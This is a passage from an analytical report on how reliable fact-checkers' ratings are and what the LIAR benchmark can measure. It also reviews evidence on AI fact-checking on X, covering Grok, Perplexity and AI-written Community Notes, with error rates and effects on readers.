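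Other studies disagree about how consistent fact-checkers are, partly because they measure different things. Michelle Amazeen found high consistency in checks of television ads from the 2008 and 2012 campaigns, but she treated every degree of inaccuracy as the same. Marietta, Barker and Bowser, in *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics* (2015), compared how PolitiFact, the *Post* and FactCheck.org handled whole topics. All three agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt, and only PolitiFact had checked claims about the influence of racism. Lelo, in *Assessing the consistency of fact-checking in political debates*, found widespread inconsistency among five Brazilian groups that checked the 2022 presidential debates, and traced it to conflicting methods and interpretations of what the candidates said. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is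 This True?*, measured 64.0 percent agreement among human fact-checkers on a sample of posts on X.

Fact-checkers therefore agree well on plain falsehoods but much less on statements in the middle of the scale, which make up more than a third of LIAR's test set.

### The case against ratings

Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, argued that the ratings claim more certainty than the methods behind them can provide. Their case has five parts:

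1. Fact-checkers choose claims without a system, so the ratings can give a false impression of how honest a politician is.
2. They give one rating to a statement that contains several claims.
3. They rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events have happened.
4. They rate claims about causes, which are often open to dispute.
5. The right context for judging a claim is itself a matter of political argument, so the rating depends on the checker's point of view.

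Uscinski and Butler conclude that fact-checkers treat facts as unambiguous when people can genuinely disagree about them. The selection of statements is the least serious problem for LIAR's labels. It distorts totals, such as a speaker's credit history, but an individual rating can be correct however editors chose the statement.

*Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks* (Nieminen and Sankari, 2021) assessed 858 PolitiFact fact-checks, 66 drawn at random from each year from 2007 to 2019, against 24 criteria. It found that PolitiFact published its sources, based every check on evidence, considered the immediate context and did not argue for policies. But PolitiFact gave one rating to several claims in 279 fact-checks (33 percent), and in 92 (11 percent) it rated something that the researchers thought nobody could check in practice.

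PolitiFact sometimes gives one rating to a statement that contains several claims. Senator Amy Klobuchar, for example, said that millions of Americans need mental health care, that Iowa has only 64 public mental health beds, and that the numbers are similar across the country. PolitiFact rated the whole statement Mostly True. Based on the figures in its article, the first claim was clearly true, the second was right or nearly so, and the third looked doubtful, since Iowa had 2 beds per 100,000 people and the country had 11.7. A benchmark that used PolitiFact's rating as the correct answer would mark a model wrong for rating the statement Half True because of the third claim, even though the model would have a good argument.

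The uncheckable claims included Mitt Romney's forecast that Pakistan would soon have more nuclear warheads than Britain, which PolitiFact rated Mostly True because experts found it plausible. Barack Obama's promise that people who liked their health plan could keep it shows the danger of rating forecasts most clearly. IVN's *How Reliable Are Fact Check Sources?* recounts that PolitiFact rated the promise True in 2008 and named it Lie of the Year in 2013. PolitiFact could defend both decisions because it rates statements by what people knew at the time. But a model with information about later events would call the 2008 promise false and be marked wrong if the label were "true".

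Whether a claim is uncheckable is also partly a matter of opinion. When the two auditors separately coded a fifth of the sample, their agreement on which claims were uncheckable was about 0.70 on a scale similar to kappa, compared with 0.92 for spotting several claims in one statement. They covered only PolitiFact's national site, while LIAR includes the state sites. If their rates held for LIAR, about 420 of the 1,267 test statements would contain several claims and about 140 would be uncheckable.

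Nieminen and Sankari found it hard to say whether PolitiFact separates True from Mostly True consistently, because the difference depends on whether a missing detail is "significant". For example, PolitiFact rated Pelosi's claim that the House had never sued a sitting president True, while noting that the claim understated past clashes between the two branches. It rated Trump's claim about the largest rise in murders in 45 years Mostly True, mainly because the claim left out the long decline that came before. Nieminen and Sankari did not assess whether the ratings were correct.

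Three statements that Wang prints show that the critique applies unevenly to LIAR. Pelosi's sentence about the health care law makes three promises, about rates, quality and access, but the printed justification deals only with rates. Her sentence is also both a prediction and a causal claim. Trump's statement about gross domestic product makes two claims, that it fell below zero in the last quarter and that it never does so, and the Pants on Fire rating rests on the second. But the third statement, a story that new Republican senators had signed a pledge to abolish food stamps, came from a self-described parody website, and none of the five objections makes its label doubtful.

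Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that Uscinski and Butler had generalised too far and had given no numbers for some of their criticisms. She presented a study showing that fact-checkers were highly consistent with one another. In response to the point about selection, she noted that fact-checkers aim to inform people about particular claims, not to show who lies most.

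Uscinski (2015) replied to Amazeen in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)* that agreement among fact-checkers does not establish their accuracy, because those who share political biases would also agree. He added that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future or disputed causes.

Uscinski is right that agreement measures reliability, and that a shared bias would produce it as readily as the truth would. But shared bias is a poor explanation for agreement on claims that anyone can look up, such as how often the economy has shrunk. It is more plausible for claims about what the national debt will do, where fact-checkers agree less. Since 2015, Amazeen's request for numbers has also been answered. The audit by Nieminen and Sankari suggests that the practices Uscinski and Butler described are common, but that most fact-checks avoid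 them.

### Why Republicans receive more false ratings

In February 2011 the political scientist Eric Ostermeier reported on the blog *Smart Politics* that PolitiFact rated Republican statements false at three times the rate of Democratic ones. Some readers take such figures as proof that Republicans are less truthful, and others as proof that PolitiFact is biased.

One party may get worse PolitiFact ratings because its politicians made more false claims in a given period, in which case equal ratings would be a sign of bias. It may also get worse ratings because journalists are more suspicious of its claims and search harder for errors, or because they read its ambiguous statements less charitably.

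Suppose that PolitiFact rates every claim it examines correctly, so that selection is the only possible source of bias. Then

ratio of the parties' odds in the ratings = ratio of their real odds × ratio of their selection factors

In PolitiFact's ratings, a party's odds of a false claim to a true one equal its real odds multiplied by a selection factor, which is how much likelier PolitiFact is to examine the party's false claims than its true ones. If Republicans' odds in the ratings are three times those of Democrats, their real odds could be three times as high with equal selection factors, or the real odds could be equal and the Republican selection factor three times as high. Real odds 1.5 times as high and a selection factor twice as high would give the same result. Counting more ratings cannot separate the two factors, because the ratings show only their product. Harsher grading of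 one party would add a third unknown.

Evidence from outside PolitiFact helps a little. Markowitz and colleagues repeated their comparison for President Joe Biden's first 100 days and found 6 of 11 PolitiFact statements in the *Post*'s list. They considered this inconsistent with a political bias, but eleven statements is a very small sample, and the comparison tests only whether two organisations choose the same claims. Nieminen and Sankari confirmed that PolitiFact checks both parties, which is weak evidence against bias. Renault and colleagues report that two AI systems rated posts by Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often, in line with earlier judgments by professionals and by crowds of ordinary people. The crowds' judgments are the most useful evidence because ordinary people are less likely to share a newsroom's outlook. But people had asked the AI systems to check those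 posts, so the choice of posts could still have affected the result.

A better study would draw statements at random from each party's speeches and have a politically balanced panel rate them, hiding the speaker whenever a statement can be understood without knowing who said it. LIAR is not a substitute for such a study because it has 37 percent more statements by Republicans than by Democrats and inherits any imbalance in which statements PolitiFact chose to check.

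The dispute over PolitiFact's ratings means that LIAR cannot test a language model's political fairness, because a model's score does not show whether the ratings are biased. If they are, a model gains points by copying the bias and an unbiased model loses points. But if the ratings are fair, a model that treats the two parties' statements as equally truthful should lose points.

### How high a meaningful score can go

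If careful people disagree about some statements, even a perfect fact-checker would not match every label. A simple calculation gives an idea of the limit. Suppose that each statement belongs on one side of the two-way cut, and that PolitiFact and the *Post* each place it correctly with probability p, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

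In Lim's first set of data, the two organisations were on the same side for 56 of 71 pairs, or 79 percent, which gives p ≈ 0.88. A model that was always right would therefore score about 88 percent against PolitiFact's labels. With only 71 pairs, that score could plausibly be anywhere from 81 to 94 percent. If the two organisations share some of their mistakes, as Uscinski suspects, both p and the perfect model's score are lower than calculated here.

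Disagreement between fact-checkers explains some of a model's mismatches with PolitiFact, but not most of the poor results on LIAR. GPT-4's best two-way score there was 68.2 percent, about 11 points below the *Post*'s agreement with PolitiFact. Part of that gap exists because the *Post*'s journalists knew who was speaking and when, and GPT-4 did not. On the six-way task, GPT-4 matched 28.1 percent of labels. Disputed labels can't account for a score that low, because Snopes and PolitiFact gave identical ratings about 70 percent of the time on scales of similar length.

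A model that scores above the limit, matching PolitiFact more often than an always-correct model would, must have learned something about PolitiFact as well as about the world. It may have learned where the editors set the boundaries between ratings, as fine-tuned models do, or it may have read the rating itself, as GPT-4o could when its prompt included PolitiFact summaries.

An overall score does not show which of a model's mismatches with PolitiFact are errors. Suppose a model differs from PolitiFact on 320 of 1,000 statements and the *Post* differs on 210. The model might agree with the *Post* on all 210 of those statements, leaving 110 ratings that neither fact-checker supports, or it might agree on none. Telling these cases apart requires a second set of human ratings for the same statements.

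### Other ways to mark the answers

One remedy is to collect ratings from several organisations and give full marks for any verdict that one of them reached, but fact-checkers seldom check the same claims. Of 100 PolitiFact statements that Markowitz and colleagues sampled, FactCheck.org had checked 21 and Snopes 8. If 6.5 percent of LIAR's statements had a match on another site, as in the study of Snopes and PolitiFact, only about 830 would remain. Organisations also use different terms, and *Are Fact-Checking Tools Reliable?* (2024) notes that one may call a claim "Misleading" while another calls it "Mostly True". The choice of checkers is narrowing too. The Dispatch, a conservative site that would add a different political outlook, has barely updated its fact-check section since October 2025, according to Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026).

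Researchers can also drop the middle labels, as AlDahoul and Zaki did. Fact-checkers disagree mostly about those, so the remaining labels are much more reliable, and a wrong answer is more likely to be a real error. But the test then leaves out statements that are partly true and misleading, which are the hardest for the public to judge. Researchers can instead keep these statements and accept a neighbouring rating as correct, because most differences between PolitiFact and the *Post* were a single step.

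The most informative method is to score the explanation as well as the verdict. For Pelosi's statement, a marker could check whether the model found that some people would pay more, and record separately how severely it judged the word "everybody". For Klobuchar's, the marker could score the three claims one by one. This would distinguish a model that found the facts and chose Half True from one that guessed False. Markers could compare the model's explanations with PolitiFact's reasoning, which LIAR-PLUS includes for each statement.

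This takes far more work than counting matches. Markers who read PolitiFact's reasoning first may also accept its choices too easily, as Wang's readers could have done. Having some markers research the claim before they see PolitiFact's article would show how much reading it first affects their judgments.

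## What happens when automated verdicts reach the public

A wrong verdict does more than lower a LIAR score when it appears under a post on the social network X, where other people can read it and act on it. Since March 2025, X users have been able to tag Grok, xAI's chatbot, in a reply and get a public answer, usually within about a minute. According to the news site Indicator, "Is this true?" was the most common message they sent it in the first six months.

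### How people use chatbots to check posts

Renault and colleagues counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, two chatbots with accounts on X, between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) sampled 169,137 exchanges with Grok in all languages and found that 17.8 percent asked for verification. About three-quarters of the users tagged Grok only once, and its replies rarely reached many people beyond the one who asked.

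Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok, and Democrats were more likely to ask Perplexity. Users from both parties asked more often about Republicans' posts, and both bots rated those posts inaccurate more often.

For 100 posts, Renault and colleagues also compared the bots' ratings with those of human fact-checkers.

| Ratings compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Grok and human fact-checkers | 54.5% |
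| Perplexity and human fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Human fact-checkers with one another | 64.0% |
| Grok and Perplexity, on all posts that both rated | 52.6% |

In 13.6 percent of the posts that both bots rated, one called the claim true and the other called it false. The bots did worse than people by a statistically significant but modest margin, which disappeared when the researchers used API versions of Grok instead of the bot on X. A September 2026 revision of the paper, *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), also found a small gap between Grok and people. Across 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a professional 57.9 percent of the time, and the three hired professionals agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time.

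Wack and Warren studied a sample of 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok called true or false, it called 51.4 percent true. As a check, they gave 600 of the requests to Perplexity, which agreed with 84 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 percent of its "false" ones. With Perplexity's judgments as the reference, the true share was 50.2 percent.

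If the two chatbots are roughly right, the posts that people doubt on X are about as likely to be accurate as false. Pelrine and colleagues had suggested that a fact-checking service like this might see mostly false statements, as in LIAR-New. A model tuned to that mixture would then label too many accurate posts on X as false.

Grok's answers were also hard to verify. Only 30.4 percent named a source or gave a link, while 59.8 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches and the rest gave no evidence.

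### Whether readers follow the verdicts

Renault and colleagues showed chatbot fact-checks to 1,592 Americans in a preregistered experiment. The checks improved the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to a check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

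An earlier experiment had a less encouraging result. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half true and half false. Some participants saw fact-checks by ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 and could not search the web, while others saw human fact-checks or none. The researchers measured *discernment*, the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones.

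ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. But reading its fact-checks did not improve people's discernment between true and false headlines, which fell by a statistically insignificant 4.5 points. Human fact-checks raised it by 18.1 points.

The difference came mainly from the true headlines. Human checks raised belief in those by 15.6 points and barely changed belief in false ones. ChatGPT called only 3 of the 20 true headlines true. It was unsure about 13 and called 4 false, which lowered belief in those 4 by 12.8 points. It was also unsure about two false headlines, which raised belief in them by 9.1 points. Abstaining protects a model's accuracy score, but readers may take "I don't know" as a sign that a claim is plausible.

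Newer chatbots that search the web have more influence, both good and bad. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 Americans and two versions of a chatbot built on GPT-5.1. One version searched only left-leaning news sites and the other only right-leaning ones, and the researchers told each to reflect its sources' outlook. Both had to cite fact-checking sites where possible. Participants rated their trust in eight headlines from 1 to 5, questioned a chatbot about each, and rated them again.

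| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline changed people's ratings about as much as a correct one. The chatbot's politics mattered much less, mainly when a chatbot that participants saw as politically distant confirmed a headline that was also distant from their views. Trust then rose less. No group rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot, so some of the change may come from participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

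Labelling a fact-check as the work of AI does not reliably make readers more cautious. In three experiments with 3,978 people, fact-checks still persuaded readers who knew that AI had been involved (Chae and Tewksbury, *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, 2024). In two experiments in the United States and Britain, AI fact-checkers reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both (University of Colorado Boulder, *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives*, 2026).

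### Why a good checker can raise mostly false alarms

Suppose a platform runs a model over 10,000 claims, 5 percent of which are false. The model flags 90 percent of the false claims and 20 percent of the true ones, the rates at which ChatGPT answered "false" in the 2024 experiment.

| | Claims | Flagged as false | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| True | 9,500 | 1,900 | 7,600 |
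| Total | 10,000 | 2,350 | 7,650 |

Only 450 of the 2,350 flags, or 19 percent, are right. The model makes many more mistakes on true claims because there are so many more of them. In general,

share of flags that are right = *f* × *c* / (*f* × *c* + (1 − *f*) × *w*)

where *f* is the share of claims that are false, *c* the share of false claims that the model catches, and *w* the share of true claims that it wrongly flags.

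The result depends heavily on *f*, the share of claims that are false. If half are false, roughly the mixture that X users ask Grok about, the same model produces 4,500 right flags and 1,000 wrong ones, so 82 percent of its flags are right. A model can therefore be useful to people who ask about claims they doubt, yet do a lot of damage when a platform runs it over everything. If only 5 percent of claims are false, most flags would be right only if *w*, the share of true claims wrongly flagged, fell below 4.7 percent.

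Several studies allow the same calculation with measured error rates. The table assumes 10,000 claims, 5 percent of them false.

| Study | Model | False claims caught | True claims wrongly flagged | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeVerna and colleagues | ChatGPT, no search | 90% | 20% | 450 | 1,900 | 19% |
| He and colleagues | GPT-5.1, left-leaning sources | 90% | up to 12% | 450 | up to 1,140 | at least 28% |
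| He and colleagues | GPT-5.1, right-leaning sources | 85% | up to 20% | 425 | up to 1,900 | at least 18% |
| Chuai and colleagues | GPT-5.4, no search | 91% | 34% | 455 | 3,230 | 12% |
| AlDahoul and Zaki | GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, no search | about 94% | about 69% | 470 | 6,555 | 7% |

For GPT-5.1, the table uses the lower accuracy of the two experiments and counts every true headline the model failed to confirm as flagged, although the model rated some of them "unverifiable". The ChatGPT figure is four out of 20 headlines, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 44 percent.

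These rates may overstate the problem for a whole platform. The studies by Chuai and colleagues and by AlDahoul and Zaki used claims that PolitiFact had chosen to check, and models probably make fewer mistakes on true statements that nobody would question. But GPT-5.1 could look up published fact-checks of the false headlines, so it would probably catch fewer new falsehoods.

The wrong flags do little harm if a person reviews them before anyone else sees them. In the first example, a reviewer would read 2,350 claims instead of 10,000 and still find 450 of the 500 false ones. X has built a system like this for its AI-written notes.

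### AI-written notes that people have to approve

Community Notes is X's system for adding corrections to posts. Volunteers write short notes with sources, and other volunteers rate them. An algorithm displays a note under a post only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. X admitted the first AI writer to the program in September 2025. Anyone can run an AI writer, but volunteers' ratings still determine which notes appear.

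X also limits how many notes an AI writer may submit, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the program at X. The limit depends on the writer's *hit rate*, the share of its notes that raters find helpful minus the share they reject. A hit rate of 10 percent allows 50 notes a day and 20 percent allows 500, so a writer that raises many false alarms loses access.

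*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports the first field test of an AI note writer, which Li and Bakker ran from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched for evidence, and GPT-5 mini decided whether a post needed a note and wrote it. The system declined to write about more than a third of the posts it received. It published 1,614 notes, which Li and Bakker compared with 1,332 human-written notes on the same set of posts.

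X displayed 18.0 percent of the human notes and 13.1 percent of the AI notes. But X gave AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it, so the AI notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. Among politically neutral raters, AI notes scored about ten percentage points higher than human ones. This advantage was smaller among right-leaning raters and shrank towards both political extremes. Among people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes also had higher average scores (0.21 against 0.18), but the difference in how many qualified for display was not statistically significant.

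A larger comparison, R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, favoured AI writers more strongly. It covers 31,464 AI notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X displayed 18.0 percent of them, compared with 8.9 percent of human notes. AI and human writers chose different posts, which may explain part of this gap, so Li and Bakker's comparison is better evidence about the quality of the writing.

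Both studies measure what raters find helpful, which can differ from what is true. Li and Bakker's raters could also tag a note as incorrect, and they did so about equally often for AI and human notes. They more often called AI notes unnecessary, typically because the writer had treated a joke, satire or an opinion as a factual claim. One AI note in the R Street data corrected a post about a security conference in Germany by explaining where a public figure had been, although the post was about the discussion there. PolitiFact's editors judge whether a statement needs checking before it reaches LIAR, so a LIAR score does not test a model's ability to make that judgment.

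Miller and colleagues report that AI writers raised the number of helpful notes per day by 86 percent. Among posts with a helpful note in June 2026, 42 percent had only AI notes, so many of those posts might otherwise have had none. AI notes also use volunteers' time more efficiently. R Street calculated that raters cast 304 ratings for each AI note that X displayed and 908 for each human-written note.

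AI note writers have done less to speed up Community Notes on X. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites findings that notes have historically appeared after about 80 percent of a post's engagement. X's own AI writer is usually the first to propose a note, but R Street found that AI and human notes took about equally long to get a decision from raters, with medians of 6.0 and 6.3 hours. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok's direct replies took a median of 59 seconds, while displayed notes appeared a median of 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Grok also answered about 30 questions for every post that received a displayed note.

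In February 2026, X tried combining AI and volunteers more closely in Collaborative Notes, where Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to volunteers' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied 10,600 posts with such notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. Feedback improved the drafts, especially when it challenged the main claim. But X displayed these notes less often than notes written by people or AI alone, largely because too few volunteers rated them.

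### Breaking news

Stanford's summary of the test of 15 models warns that the models could do worse on breaking news than on PolitiFact's older claims, and evidence from the Israel-Iran war supports this. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* examines Grok's replies in June 2025, including 312 about an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport. The video had more than 6.8 million views. Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31 percent of Grok's replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Some replies placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute. After the note appeared, Grok cited it 67 times to reject the video but still sometimes called the footage real.

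Accurate reporting also misled Grok. When users asked about an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv, it found news reports of real strikes and concluded that the video was authentic, though the reports were evidence only that strikes had happened. Grok was more careful about a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent, consistently answering in more than 170 replies that it could not verify the claim.

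Newer versions have not removed the problem. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, Grok sometimes missed manipulated material and sometimes answered correctly, citing professional fact-checkers. Indicator advises against trusting a single answer from Grok about fast-moving news or images of war, but notes research suggesting that, across many answers, Grok may be right more often than wrong.

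Models can also be out of date. In autumn 2025, one AI note writer described an event from that September as happening after Donald Trump's presidency had ended. Volunteers rejected the note, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025).

### True statements that get flagged

Flagging a post reduces its audience. Miller and colleagues cite a finding that reposts fell by 46 percent after a Community Note appeared under a misleading post. If a wrong note has the same effect, a true post loses nearly half of its later reposts. A platform that automatically showed flagged posts to fewer people would also penalise true posts that were wrongly flagged, with no volunteers to stop it.

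An AI-written note can do damage even if volunteers never approve it. In October 2025, the television channel MSNBC posted current footage of a large protest in Boston, and an AI writer proposed a note that wrongly dated the video to 2017. Volunteers never approved the note, but screenshots of the draft spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post that he later deleted. The AI writer eventually corrected itself, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

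Wrong notes that get past the volunteers seem to be uncommon. In Wack and Warren's sample, 1.6 percent of the posts that Grok judged true had a displayed note, compared with 7.0 percent of those it judged false. More than a third of the notes on "true" posts added context without disputing the main claim, and Grok will have misjudged some of the other posts. Bias against particular speakers probably causes fewer wrong flags than ordinary error does, since changing a poster's job had almost no effect on the newest commercial models.

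The larger problem may be that X doesn't display notes confirming that a post is accurate, though it has announced plans to allow them. AI writers cannot submit such notes. Volunteers wrote 2,981 confirming notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample, and X displayed none of them.

The trust changes measured by He and colleagues give a rough idea of the harm from wrong flags. Suppose the chatbot with left-leaning sources checks 10,000 claims, 5 percent of them false. If readers see only the flags, 450 right flags each lower trust in a false claim by 0.78 points, a total gain of about 350. Up to 1,140 wrong flags each lower trust in a true claim by 0.96 points, a total loss of up to about 1,090. If readers also see the 8,360 correct confirmations, each of which raises trust in a true claim by 0.93 points, the gain grows by about 7,800. These totals mean little in themselves, because the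 calculation assumes that people react to every claim as participants reacted to political headlines. But it suggests that an automated checker could do more good by confirming true claims than by flagging false ones.

### One model's mistakes, many times over

When newsrooms check a claim separately, one can catch another's mistake. If five checkers each wrongly flag 20 percent of true claims, independently of one another, a majority will wrongly flag only about 6 percent of true claims. Five copies of one model with the same error rate that always give the same answer will still flag 20 percent, and a reader who asks all five will feel more certain for no good reason.

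Real systems fall between these cases. He and colleagues found that their chatbots gave highly consistent verdicts on the same headline in different conversations, so different users would get the same mistakes. Grok gave contradictory answers about the airport video, so some users got wrong answers while others did not. Grok and Perplexity disagree often enough that asking both would expose some mistakes.

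Different models can also share sources. R Street found that AI note writers frequently cite Reuters, Snopes, the Associated Press and PolitiFact. An error by one of these could therefore spread through many notes, as could any slant in the sources, such as the left-leaning mixture that search models cited when checking PolitiFact claims.

Because of this dependence, the decline of human checking is also a problem for the models. Meta has replaced its American fact-checkers with its own version of Community Notes. A working paper described by Indicator found that requests for notes, contributors, notes and ratings on X all fell relative to their earlier trend in the three months after Grok's launch. R Street found that the number of human notes then stayed fairly stable as AI note-writing grew, so the AI writers themselves may not be driving people away.

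### Who runs the checker

Whoever operates a chatbot can change its verdicts for everyone at once. In a study by He and colleagues, a list of permitted news sites and a paragraph of instructions changed the chatbot's political outlook, and people's trust still shifted with its verdicts. When participants could choose, 88.8 percent of liberals picked the left-leaning version and 64.2 percent of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. The split between Grok's users and Perplexity's on X suggests that people sort themselves the same way outside the laboratory.

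In July 2025, the widely used chatbot Grok posted antisemitic comments that praised Adolf Hitler, as Fortune (2025) reported. People were also using it to check the news at the time.

Control over Community Notes is also becoming concentrated. Indicator calculated that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. In June, a single writer, the Community Writer, produced 52 percent of the notes that raters found helpful. X's team built it, and it runs on versions of Grok.

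Volunteers' ratings limit how far the operator of an AI writer can slant notes, because a note has to win over raters on both sides. X also publishes the Community Writer's code, the notes and ratings, and the algorithm that selects which notes appear, so outsiders can check for a slant. X still decides which posts AI writers receive and how many notes they may submit. No volunteers screen Grok's direct replies before users see them.
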